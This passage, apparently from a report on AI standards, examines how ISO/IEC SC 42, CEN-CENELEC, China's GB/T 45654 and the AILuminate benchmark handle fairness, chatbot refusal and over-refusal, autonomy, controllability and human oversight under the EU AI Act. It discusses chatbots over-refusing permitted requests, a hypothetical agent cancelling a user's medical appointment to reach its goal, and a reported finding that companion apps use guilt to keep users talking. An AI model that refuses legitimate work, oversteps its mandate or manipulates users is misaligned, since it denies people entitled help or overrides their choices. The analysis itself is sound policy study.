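Gornet proposes writing standards for particular sectors, so that requirements can suit the technology and its use. The few sector-specific documents in her survey covered only biometrics and healthcare. A hiring standard could specify which groups to compare and how many applicants a reliable comparison needs. It could also require evidence before an employer counts a career break against an applicant. This would improve on a standard that has to suit both hiring tools and medical scanners.

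A narrower scope would do less to resolve the underlying dispute, because the employer and the rejected applicant belong to the same sector. Gornet also argues that a standard should not dictate which definition of fairness applies to a given use, so even her sector standards would not settle the choice among the four measures. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) suggests setting acceptable thresholds in the assessments of a system's effects on fundamental rights. The thresholds could then fit each context, but the organisation carrying out the assessment would have considerable influence over its own threshold.

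In Europe, CEN-CENELEC (2024) adopted TS 12791 in December 2024 without linking it to any EU law. JTC 21 has also been writing a standard of its own, on "concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems", which was still being drafted in July 2025, according to *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025). In June 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reported that nobody had provided a universal standard for fair AI, though its source was a 2021 article.

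Davis and Schmidt think that European drafters should have an easier task than SC 42 in one respect, because they can rely on the EU's fundamental rights and don't need worldwide agreement. But they think a vague standard would give companies little guidance, while a prescriptive one could not suit every system and set of values. Like Tartaro, they doubt that committee members with different interests could agree.

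European law may help the drafters less than this suggests. The British test of a "particular disadvantage" derives from EU directives, which also give no number and do not mention equalised odds or predictive parity. The law requires a company to justify a disadvantage, but does not specify which of the four measures shows that one exists. If the committee responds by having each company choose a measure and give its reasons, the European standard will require much the same as TS 12791.

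## How refusal is standardised

Before judging whether a chatbot's answer was fair, a tester often has to decide whether it should have answered at all. A system refuses when it declines a request, for example by replying that it cannot help. It can err by helping with something it should have declined, such as a plan to poison a neighbour, or by declining something it should have answered, such as a question about killing weeds. Researchers call the second error over-refusal.

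### Why people draw the line in different places

A crude safeguard blocks more harmful requests by also refusing more harmless ones. A chatbot that refuses every message containing the word "kill" will refuse some people planning a poisoning, along with many gardeners asking about weeds. More capable models can tell these requests apart, but sometimes the words of a request don't reveal its purpose. Suppose that 1,000 people ask how to open a lock without a key, and that 990 of them are locked out of their homes while ten are burglars. If they all use the same words, the chatbot has to treat them alike. Research might establish how many of the burglars would have found instructions elsewhere, but it could not establish how many locked-out people it is worth refusing to prevent one burglary.

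Other requests raise questions about free speech and paternalism. A joke about a head of state is ordinary satire in one country and a crime in another. An adult who asks for a week-long fasting plan is mainly risking their own health, so a refusal may protect them but also overrides their judgement about their own body.

Companies also have an incentive to worry more about a chatbot helping a poisoner than about it refusing a gardener, because helping the poisoner would make the news, while the gardener would probably just look elsewhere.

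### What SC 42 is writing

SC 42's published scopes and drafts on generative AI mostly specify vocabulary, testing methods and ways of managing risk, and none states which requests a model should decline.

The vocabulary is in a draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which national bodies voted on between August and November 2025. The draft defines "prompt" and "large language model" but not refusal. It describes AI alignment as ensuring that a system's use and outcomes "are aligned with the values and expectations of humans", and safety alignment as the part of this work that puts safeguards in place. Like SC 42's definition of trustworthiness, this description does not specify whose values and expectations count when people disagree.

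The ISO/IEC 42119 series includes several documents on testing. Under Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), testers choose their methods according to the system's risks. Part 7 will give guidance on planning and carrying out red teaming, according to its scope on the ISO/IEC project page. Part 8 is the most relevant to refusal because it covers chatbots and other systems that answer text with text. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), IMDA and EnterpriseSG announced that Singapore had put Part 8 forward for discussion at SC 42's April meeting. They called it the first international standard of its kind, although ISO/IEC lists it as a Technical Specification.

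The ISO/IEC proposal for this eighth part calls for a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" without figures such as a minimum number of prompts. It distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking, which compares results with "a pre-defined target or criteria". Somebody must therefore decide whether a good chatbot answers the question about the lock before testers can score a chatbot's reply to it. The proposal does not assign that decision to anyone. But the finished text is supposed to set out "key concerns" for tests to cover, so the committee may still have to discuss which subjects matter.

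China's national body made the proposal that comes nearest to regulating content. ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) includes the proposal and an outline of the text, with a list of objectives for generative AI. Developers should consider, for example, whether a system makes it easier to build biological weapons or encourages suicide. Under accuracy, content needs to "align with mainstream social values", while under fairness it should align with "various preferences in society". A chatbot cannot always do both. If most people in a country disapprove of divorce, a wife who asks for help leaving her husband has a preference that conflicts with mainstream values, and the outline has no rule about when to refuse her. The project had reached the committee draft stage by May 2026, according to ISO/IEC, but the published scope doesn't show whether the phrase about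 mainstream values is still in the text.

IEEE's P3419 project will establish criteria for evaluating large language models. Roberts and Ziosi mention it in their study of fairness standards but do not describe any criterion for refusal.

### China's two question banks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets numerical limits for both errors. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires a service to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously induce "illegal and unhealthy information". It also requires that "all other questions shall be answered", so over-refusal breaches the standard.

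To test this, the company that provides the service builds two banks of questions and updates them at least once a month.

| | Questions to refuse | Questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of the bank | 500 | 500 |
| Required subjects | 17 risks: eight under "socialist core values" and nine kinds of discrimination | 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnicity and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health |
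| Minimum per subject | 20 | 20 |
| Minimum sample for the test | 300 | 300 |
| Result needed | At least 95% refused | At most 5% refused |

A chatbot that refused everything would pass the first test, which uses questions it should refuse, but fail the second, which uses questions it should answer. With samples of 300 questions, a chatbot may make no more than 15 mistakes on each test. The two question banks cover some of the same subjects, so a company cannot pass by blocking every question about Chinese history or ethnic minorities.

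The limit on over-refusal still does little to protect free speech. In a separate test with at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks, including harming the national image. A chatbot may thus have to answer a question about a failed government policy without embarrassing the government. The standard's list of terms does not define refusal, so it is unclear whether a bland reply that avoids the question counts as an answer.

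Equal percentages also permit very unequal numbers of errors. Suppose a service receives 100,000 questions, of which it should refuse 1,000. If it performs exactly at the limits, it wrongly answers 50 questions and wrongly refuses 4,950. Everyday questions are probably easier than those in the banks, so the real numbers should be lower, but the imbalance would remain as long as most questions are harmless.

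The eight risks under "socialist core values" include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting separatism, promoting terrorism, spreading pornography, and spreading false and harmful information. Endangering someone's physical or mental health is in another group, which the refusal bank does not have to cover. A company must include at least 20 questions about this risk in the separate test of answers, but its refusal bank could meet the minimum without any questions about suicide.

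### How the Chinese committee settled on numbers

The national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, released a preliminary draft of its rules in October 2023. The finished version, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), followed in February 2024 as technical document TC260-003. Its main text included the rates of 95 and 5 per cent as requirements. A draft national standard followed in May 2024, and the final standard appeared a year later.

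The national standard is looser than TC260-003 in some respects. It keeps the rule on refusal and the 90 per cent limit in the main text, but moves the 95 and 5 per cent rates to an appendix marked "for reference". Under that appendix, a service that misses them is still "non-compliant", which leaves their status rather unclear. In 2024, TC260-003 also required companies to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the national standard, each company sets and announces its own limit.

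The 2025 text lists 41 drafting organisations. They include Baidu, Huawei Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, several universities, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no consumer group or foreign company. Neither text records a vote or an objection, or gives a reason for choosing 95 and 5 per cent. One of the main drafters has the same name as the Alibaba employee whom China proposed to lead the SC 42 project on generative AI risks.

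Agreement was easier because the state had already decided which content was unacceptable. SAC/TC260 defined "illegal and unhealthy information" by reference to 11 illegal and nine unhealthy types in existing rules for online content. *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in the law firm publication Conventus Law, compared a draft with those rules and found that its prohibitions generally, though not exactly, matched them. The drafters could therefore discuss how reliably a chatbot should refuse separatist content without discussing whether people should be free to advocate separatism. The government had settled most of the difficult questions for them, as toxicologists had for the committee on finger paint, but it did not need the agreement of the people whose speech it restricts.

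Companies also had a practical reason to want a clear pass mark. They have to file their services with the authorities, and TC260-003 calls for a safety assessment with each filing. A company that knows it needs 285 refusals out of 300 can prepare for the test.

The committee set how often a service may err but left much of what counts as an error to each company, which writes its own questions and its own procedure for judging the answers. The standard does not define "discrimination" or "national image", so two companies could accept the 95 per cent rate and still put the same question about an ethnic minority in opposite banks. In its introduction to its translation of the national standard, a research centre at Georgetown University also considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

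### AILuminate

Outside China, one of the best-known benchmarks for harmful answers is AILuminate, produced by the consortium MLCommons. MLCommons has more than 125 member organisations and was previously known for its tests of computing speed. AILuminate launched in December 2024 and uses more than 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

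A working group within the consortium agreed the categories. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* credits AI companies, academics and civil society with developing the benchmark, and *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as open. But there was no national enquiry in which each country could vote. The categories include violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, child sexual exploitation, suicide, hate, privacy and defamation, but not subverting the state. Both this list and the Chinese one reflect judgements about what matters most, though AILuminate's would probably attract less opposition in Europe or North America.

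A second AI model assesses the answers. According to MLCommons (2025), developers have no access to this evaluator and do not see the test prompts in advance, so they cannot easily train a chatbot to pass. Most grades compare the chatbot with a reference system. A chatbot is rated "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many hazardous answers as the reference system, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. Only the top grade has an absolute limit, of fewer than one hazardous answer in 1,000. With a relative scale, the working group does not have to decide how much harm is acceptable, but the reference system may be too harmful or too cautious.

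AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) explains that the benchmark primarily measures how readily a system gives hazardous answers to malicious or vulnerable users. This covers only the first of the two errors, so a chatbot that refused every request could earn the top grade despite being useless. The Chinese test is better designed in this respect, whatever one thinks of the content it suppresses.

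MLCommons is a liaison organisation to SC 42. It reports that two parts of the 42119 series cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, and it is helping to write the eighth part. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme based on AILuminate. Google, Microsoft, KPMG and Qualcomm back the programme, which is meant to connect general standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 with the measured performance of AI systems. Google and Microsoft sell such systems, so they have an interest in what AILuminate counts as hazardous.

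### Who would decide under a division of labour

Roberts and Ziosi want formal bodies to leave detailed tests to organisations like MLCommons. They point out that a standard for shipping containers can specify everything a manufacturer needs, from dimensions to strength. AI changes too quickly for that, so they propose adding a layer of detailed specifications beneath the standards.

They also consider replacing the formal bodies, as newer organisations did with internet standards. But internet companies needed common rules for their products to work together, and AI companies have less reason to agree on rules that mainly protect other people. Formal bodies can supply some outside pressure through certification and their links with governments. They think speeding up ISO's procedures would not solve the problem, because it would weaken consensus and still leave ISO slower than a consortium.

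This is a sensible way to organise the technical work, because a consortium doesn't have to wait years for an international vote to replace prompts that developers have learned to recognise. But the proposal assumes that the formal body has settled the aim. MLCommons describes its own role in the same way, with ISO setting "broad direction, clear objectives" and benchmarks turning them into metrics. It compares this with car safety ratings, which encouraged manufacturers to build safer cars. But the aim of those ratings, like that of standards for child car seats, is not in dispute, whereas people disagree about whether a chatbot should help a novelist write a racist character.

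SC 42 has set no objective for what a model should decline, so the consortium's working group that writes the benchmark has to choose the hazard categories itself. The evaluator then applies that value choice to thousands of answers. When an SC 42 document cites the benchmark, a buyer may assume that the member countries have endorsed the categories, although they approved only a reference to the benchmark as an example.

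SC 42 could reduce this problem without agreeing on a list of categories. It could require anyone who publishes a refusal benchmark to name the people who chose the categories, to test for over-refusal as well as harmful answers, and to publish borderline cases with the expected responses. Countries that disagree about blasphemy could all vote for such a rule. The benchmark's writers would still choose the categories, but others could see and criticise their choices.

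### Rules written by developers

The companies that build the models currently settle most refusal questions themselves. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic has a similar document that it calls a constitution. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a reorganised version of its spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that the company sets. These values can conflict, as when harm minimisation is a reason to refuse the adult who wants to fast for a week while human agency is a reason to help. OpenAI expects more capable models to use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover, so the outcome depends partly on how the company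 trains them.

A consensus standard would give outsiders a formal way to influence rules on refusal. A consumer organisation can write to OpenAI, but the company need not reply, whereas SC 42 must respond to every comment from a national standards body. A company could not rewrite an international standard on its own, and buyers could compare products against the same text.

Standardising refusal would also have drawbacks. A standard takes years to develop, and a committee would find it hard to turn good judgement into requirements that an auditor can check. Someone refused by one chatbot can now try another, but that would not help if every chatbot followed the same list.

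The list would probably also be short. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but generally legal in the United States. If 30 countries voted, eight could block an International Standard that took either position, so the committee would be tempted to leave the subject out or use a phrase such as "mainstream social values". It could more easily agree that models should not explain how to make biological weapons, but the leading developers already prohibit that.

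A limit on over-refusal would add more, since companies have less reason to adopt one voluntarily. China's standard shows that a committee can write one, but its list of questions that chatbots should answer begins with China's political system. An international committee would first have to agree on some questions that every chatbot should answer.

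## How autonomy is standardised

When a chatbot refuses to help an adult plan a week-long fast, it limits that person's autonomy, meaning their ability to decide for themselves. Engineers also use the word for a machine's capacity to act without anyone controlling it. Increasing one kind of autonomy does not always reduce the other. A driverless taxi that needs no human help can give a blind passenger more freedom to travel. A companion app that pressures a lonely user to keep talking may have little autonomy as a machine and still weaken the user's.

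### Autonomy and automation in ISO/IEC 22989

SC 42's basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines autonomy only for machines, and very strictly. An autonomous system can change "its intended domain of use or goal without external intervention, control or oversight". A system is merely automated if it functions without human intervention "under specified conditions". Heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy, means operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight.

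A warehouse robot that picks orders all night without help is therefore automated but not autonomous. It would become autonomous only if it could decide by itself to guard the building instead. The vocabulary arranges systems on seven levels:

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The operator controls everything |
| 1 | Assistance | The system assists the operator |
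| 2 | Partial automation | The system handles some sub-functions, and an outside agent stays in control |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system does a specific job, and an outside agent stands ready to take over |
| 4 | High automation | The system does parts of its mission alone |
| 5 | Full automation | The system does its whole mission alone |
| 6 | Autonomy | The system can change its own goal or domain of use |

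The first six levels resemble those that SAE International, an association of engineers, uses for cars. According to *Trust and Safety* (2021), SAE avoided the word "autonomous" because outside robotics it also means self-governance, and even a fully automated car follows algorithms and its users' commands. The table of contents of the joint ISO and SAE version, available from DIN, lists "autonomous" under "deprecated terms".

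Hardly any product on the market has autonomy under SC 42's definition, but other texts define autonomy less strictly. ISO's vocabulary for robots calls a robot autonomous if it can do its intended tasks by sensing its surroundings, without human intervention, so the warehouse robot qualifies. The EU AI Act defines AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", which it explains as some independence from human involvement.

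*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) counts SC 42's definition among those based on the absence of human oversight, and favours rating supervision and capability separately. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing supervision or correction. Separate ratings are useful in practice because a buyer would want to know both what a program can do and whether anyone is supervising it. A program that can run a payroll for a month has that ability whether or not an accountant is watching.

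### A slide from machines to people

SC 42's 2022 ethics report, TR 24368, reprinted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023), adopts the vocabulary's definitions. Its passage on human control of technology mentions human review of important decisions, then "respecting the autonomy of users affected by automated decisions". Under the official definition of autonomy, this would refer to the users' ability to change their own domain of use, which the committee can't have meant. The report uses both "autonomy" and "agency" for people, though "agency", defined as the "ability to define one's goals and act upon them", fits better.

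The shift matters because it allows review by any human to replace a choice by the person affected. Suppose software proposes to stop a tenant's housing benefit and an official confirms the decision. A human controlled the technology, but the tenant had no say. The report's list of ways to achieve human control includes both operator review and the ability to opt out of automated decisions. A company could adopt only the first and still believe it had respected people's autonomy.

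The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, puts the two meanings of autonomy in one criterion, though the heading names them separately as the autonomy of the application and "user autonomy". The criterion has four levels, from pure assistance to "human-out-of-the-loop". The desired level depends on the application's objectives, so whoever sets those objectives can decide how much autonomy the user has.

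### Controllability in TS 8200

SC 42's specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) deals only with machines. Controllability is the property that lets a controller intervene in how a system functions, and the specification sets two conditions for it. The system must represent its state to the controller well enough to permit control, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The benefits software could meet the first condition by displaying the payments it is about to stop, and the second by obeying an order to pause.

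Developers have to consider the control points where control enters the system, such as a switch or a software function, and how one controller hands over to another. They can weigh the time, energy and complexity of a handover against its benefits. Control is effective only if it works as intended, goes through the right control points and has acceptable side effects. The specification also covers testing and has separate requirements for systems that keep learning while in use.

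The committee leaves others to decide who or what controls an AI system. It defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", so one program could supervise another, and it states in the introduction that the document "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". That statement was missing from the project proposal that ISO/IEC members considered in 2021. The proposal also called for handovers to be "easily executable", while the published introduction has them take place within reasonable limits "ideally". The softer wording may be editorial, since ISO's drafting rules keep requirements out of introductions.

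The word "safe" contains a less visible value judgement. A safe state is defined as one without "unwanted consequences", but the definition does not specify whose wishes count. In the committee's example, an AI system wrongly predicts that a borrower won't repay and blocks the loan. The committee comments that this failure does not mean the system entered an unsafe state. That is reasonable if "unsafe" means that the system has become dangerous or escaped control, but the refusal is still an unwanted consequence for the borrower.

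### Work on human oversight

SC 42 describes controllability as "a technical prerequisite of human oversight". Oversight requires both a way to stop the system and someone monitoring it. The committee began a separate project on oversight in 2023, and the enquiry vote on the draft opened in November 2025. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) extends TS 8200 and describes oversight as human control and monitoring. As guidance, it can recommend a level of oversight but is not meant to impose one. In Germany, anyone could comment on the ISO/IEC draft until 16 February 2026, although a copy cost at least €74.40.

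The European committee, JTC 21, is writing a text with requirements, the third part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It addresses organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. The text was still a draft for comment on 30 July 2026, when BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) appeared in Britain. Enrico Panai, one of the convenors listed for the project, supervised Tartaro's thesis. Tartaro argues there that standards cannot provide technical means of implementing vague and contestable legal requirements, and the question of how much oversight is enough is a good test of that argument.

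### Audits afterwards or a person beforehand

Suppose a city buys software that stops housing benefit payments when it flags a claim as possible fraud. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk, and Article 14(3) requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The vendor offers to audit a sample of decisions after they take effect. A tenants' rights group wants an official to approve each decision before a payment stops.

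Both sides can appeal to every part of the phrase. On risk, the vendor points out that the city can repay a wrongly stopped benefit, and the group replies that it cannot undo an eviction. On context, the vendor mentions the city's staff shortage, while the group mentions tenants who have no savings. On autonomy, the vendor could cite SC 42's vocabulary and argue that its software has no autonomy because it can't change its own goal. That argument should fail because the Act explains autonomy differently, but CEN has adopted SC 42's definition as a European Standard.

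The rest of Article 14 narrows the dispute. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use and, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to override or reverse its outputs and stop it. Audits alone would probably not meet these requirements. But the vendor could add a stop button and an override, because the article requires that people can intervene and does not generally require them to approve every decision. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, where two people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

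Suppose the software flags 500 payments in a month, of which 400 are fraudulent and 100 are legitimate. If the vendor audits a random tenth, it can expect to find ten of the 100 mistakes, weeks after the tenants lost the money. If an official instead spends 20 minutes reviewing each file before the payment is stopped, the work takes about 167 hours. Suppose the official catches 60 of the mistakes, misses 40 and also lets 20 fraudulent claims through. Whether protecting 60 tenants from losing their benefit justifies 167 hours of work and 20 fraudulent payments is a value judgement. Audits can also prevent later mistakes. If the ten mistakes reveal a fault and repairing it halves the error rate, only 50 tenants will wrongly lose their benefit the next month, close to the 40 under live review. The city could also use both methods.

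Michigan's experience partly supports the rights group. Between 2013 and 2015, the state used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that a later review overturned 85 per cent of about 40,000 accusations made by the software alone, and 44 per cent of about 22,600 in which a person had been involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of the value of human review. But the 44 per cent error rate also suggests that officials can approve a machine's mistakes.

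None of the documents on oversight settles the dispute:

| Document | What it contributes | Does it decide? |
|---|---|---|
| TS 8200 | Someone or something must be able to observe and stop the software | No, and the controller may be another program |
| SC 42's oversight guidance | Advice on human control and monitoring | No, it is not meant to impose a duty |
| JTC 21's draft | Requirements for all sectors | Not yet, because the text is unfinished |
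| Article 14 | People must be able to intervene during use | Only in part |

In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, the legal scholar Veale discussed the version of Article 14 in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which lacked the word "commensurate". He asked how unsure a system must be before it warns its overseer, and whether 80 per cent confidence is enough to justify a red warning. He argued that a committee makes a value-laden decision if it picks a figure, and hardly sets a standard if it leaves the figure to the provider. His second point is a little too strong, because a standard can usefully require a provider to state its figure and defend it. That requirement would not help the tenant much, though, if any defence were enough to meet it.

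JTC 21 could go further by requiring prior approval for actions whose harm cannot be undone. The group would then get what it wants if a stopped payment counted as irreversible. The committee would still have to decide whether it does, and a standard written for every sector is poorly suited to discussing consequences such as eviction.

### Agents

These questions become harder with AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions instead of just answering. SC 42's vocabulary defines an AI agent as something automated that perceives and reacts to its surroundings and acts "to achieve its goals". A thermostat arguably meets this definition. The vocabulary also describes AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", so people presumably set the agent's goals.

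An agent told to book the cheapest trip to a conference might cancel its user's medical appointment to make an earlier flight possible. It would have kept its goal but added a step the user never wanted. The definition of autonomy doesn't settle whether adding that step counts as changing a goal. If it doesn't count, the agent is still only automated under the definition, even if its behaviour surprises people.

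TS 8200 and the oversight draft cover agents because they apply to AI systems generally, but they were not designed for agents. An official who can review 500 benefit decisions in a month cannot approve every click of an agent that makes thousands in an hour. TS 8200 allows the controller to be non-human, and this may therefore become its most important provision. A company could have one model watch another and meet both conditions of controllability, but if the agent were high-risk, Article 14 would still call for oversight by natural persons.

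SC 42 has not yet published a standard devoted to agents, but other bodies have begun related work. In November 2025, SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025), authorised a workshop on possible standards for "intelligent uncrewed systems". In the United States, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. CSO Online's *US dominance of agentic AI at the heart of new NIST initiative* (2026) describes it as a listening exercise that NIST hopes will lead to a roadmap. Both efforts are at an early stage, and neither settles how much an agent should do before checking with a person.

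### Systems that influence people

The companion app that begs its user to stay would raise few problems under any of these documents. It is controllable because its maker can observe it, pause it and change its instructions, even though its user loses some control. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), found that popular companion apps responded to more than a third of users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something.

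IEEE has come closer to this problem than SC 42. IEEE 7014, published in 2024, concerns "emulated empathy", meaning technology that detects, measures, responds to or simulates emotions and other states of mind. It sets out a model of ethical considerations and practices for designing, making and using such technology. Its published scope does not ban any use or limit how strongly a system may influence someone. As with the ranking of values under IEEE 7000, much depends on the maker's judgement. An app that detects sadness late at night could suggest calling a friend, offer to keep talking or advertise a premium subscription. Makers have to consider the ethics of each option, but they may still choose differently from one another.

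The AI Act is stricter on some of these issues. It prohibits systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, though a chatbot's plea to keep chatting for ten more minutes would seldom cause that much harm.

IEEE began a follow-on project, P7014.1, on emulated empathy in general-purpose AI that people treat as a partner, including companions and personal assistants. Although it addresses companions more directly than the other texts do, it will bind their makers least, because it is to be a recommended practice, a type of IEEE document that relies on "should". A maker of companion apps could disregard any advice against guilt-inducing goodbyes. The weaker form may make agreement easier in a young field where companies, psychologists and users have very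 different ideas of a healthy attachment.

A third IEEE project, P7008, was meant to deal with nudging. IEEE approved it in 2017 and described nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" by a system that aim to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. The group was to set out typical nudges and methods for designing them ethically. The description is much broader than the usual meaning in economics, where a nudge leaves people free to choose otherwise. It covers both a reminder to take a walk and a concealed manipulation, and the group would have had to separate the two. A reminder to walk may serve the user's own goal, a public health campaign or an insurer's profits, and people disagree about which of these justifies influencing someone who hasn't asked for it.

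By 2025, eight years after approving P7008, IEEE had published no standard from it, so designers could not turn to it for an agreed line between persuasion and manipulation. As with P7011, the delay alone does not show that values were the obstacle.

### Whether autonomy differs between cultures

SC 42's national bodies have left little evidence that autonomy means different things in different cultures, as people often say it does. CEN and CENELEC approved the European edition of ISO/IEC 22989, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), "without any modification". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Terminology* (2022) is also identical to the international standard, and a catalogue entry for that standard lists identical versions in Japan, Australia, Norway and Poland. India, Japan and Australia adopted the text voluntarily, while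 Poland had to because CEN members must adopt European Standards and withdraw conflicting ones.

These adoptions are weak evidence that cultures agree about autonomy, because they cover the definition of a machine that changes its own goals, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers have no obvious cultural reason to differ on that. TR 24368 is the best place to look for differences over a person's right to decide. In it, SC 42 attached its note on cultural differences to "fairness" but not to "agency". The committee may have thought agency uncontroversial, or nobody may have raised the point.

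The recorded objections do not show national positions on individual choice either. For example, when ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 members agreed in October 2024 to give a project on classifying AI systems nine more months, the United Kingdom objected to the extension rather than to a definition. China's outline for guidance on generative AI comes closest to a national position on individual choice, but it appeals to both "mainstream social values" and varied preferences.

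Better evidence comes from medicine, in a survey of 800 older people in Los Angeles that Leslie Blackhall and colleagues published in 1995. Among European Americans, 87 per cent thought doctors should tell a patient about a cancer that had spread, compared with 47 per cent of Korean Americans. Sixty-five per cent of European Americans thought the patient should make the decisions about life support, compared with 28 per cent of Korean Americans. Many Korean Americans preferred to leave these decisions to the family. The survey gives some support to the claim about cultures, but opinion was also divided within both groups, and a country's single vote would have concealed that.

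A committee writing a standard for health chatbots would face this disagreement. For example, an elderly patient's son might ask the chatbot to tell him his mother's diagnosis and keep it from her. A rule protecting her right to know would satisfy most of the European Americans in the survey but trouble about half of the Korean Americans. SC 42's definitions of autonomy, automation and control would not help the committee decide whether to adopt that rule.

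## What happens when a law relies on the standard

A company can ignore SC 42's definitions of autonomy and control. But if it sells benefits software in Europe, it will have to obey the EU AI Act, which relies on standards to set out how to comply. When a committee leaves a value question open in one of these standards, a company can choose the answer that suits it and still gain legal protection by following the standard.

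### From the Act to the Official Journal

The EU has written many of its product laws in this way since 1985. Lawmakers set essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve, and standards organisations work out the technical details. For high-risk AI systems, the chain has five steps:

1. The AI Act sets the essential requirements. Articles 9 to 15 cover subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and Article 17 requires a quality management system.
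2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on these subjects. It made its first request in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025.
3. JTC 21 drafts the standards, and the national bodies comment and vote. In each standard, Annex ZA matches the clauses to articles of the Act.
4. The Commission assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
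5. Authorities then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. This is the presumption of conformity.

A company may prove compliance without following the standard. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, that is harder and more expensive, so companies that want to stay competitive have little choice but to follow it. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that a standard lets a company refer to a shared method that somebody has already found adequate, instead of defending its own method in detail.

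The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials observe JTC 21 and that about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. These officials advise on the law but do not write the standards. The Commission will check whether each standard offers a "guaranteed level of protection", but it considers the technical content a matter for the standards bodies. A limit on how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject is both technical content and a decision about people's rights, so this division of labour leaves it unclear who should set the limit.

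### Why an open question matters more in a harmonised standard

If a voluntary standard lets a company choose its own tolerance for errors, customers can decide what the resulting certificate is worth. A harmonised standard has legal effects for people who are not customers. Lawmakers leave the meaning of "acceptable" to the standard, and the committee leaves it to the company. The company that the law was meant to restrain therefore decides what is acceptable, and the authorities presume that it has done what the lawmakers wanted.

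Often nobody else has to approve the answer before the product goes on sale. For most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education and social benefits, the company that provides the system carries out its own conformity assessment. A provider of biometric systems may also assess itself if it applies harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an assessor (usually a private firm) that an EU country has approved for this work. For biometric systems, applying the standards therefore removes the need for an outside check as well as the need to argue that the system complies with the Act.

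The presumption covers only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law. Article 82 also lets national authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but endangers people's rights. But an authority has to notice the problem first, and an applicant may never learn that software was involved.

The Act contains many such open questions. Veale went through the Commission's 2021 proposal and listed choices that a standards committee would face:

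| Subject | Wording in the proposal | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Residual risk "is judged acceptable" | Whether a demeaning stereotype counts as a harm even if nobody loses a job or a loan |
| Data | "relevant assumptions" | Whether a developer may treat recorded crime as a measure of crime |
| Record-keeping | Traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" | How much data to collect about people in order to protect them |
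| Accuracy | "an appropriate level" | Whether any error rate is too high to permit |

Veale calls the search for bias the most visible value question in the Act and warns against treating it as the central one. The row on data supports his warning. A developer who trains a policing tool on arrest records has already made a judgment about what makes someone a criminal before anyone tests the tool for bias.

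His list is a set of questions about a draft law, so it can't show how a committee would answer them. Lawmakers also changed some of the wording, but they kept "acceptable" and "appropriate", which are now in Articles 9(5) and 15(1).

### Acceptable risk

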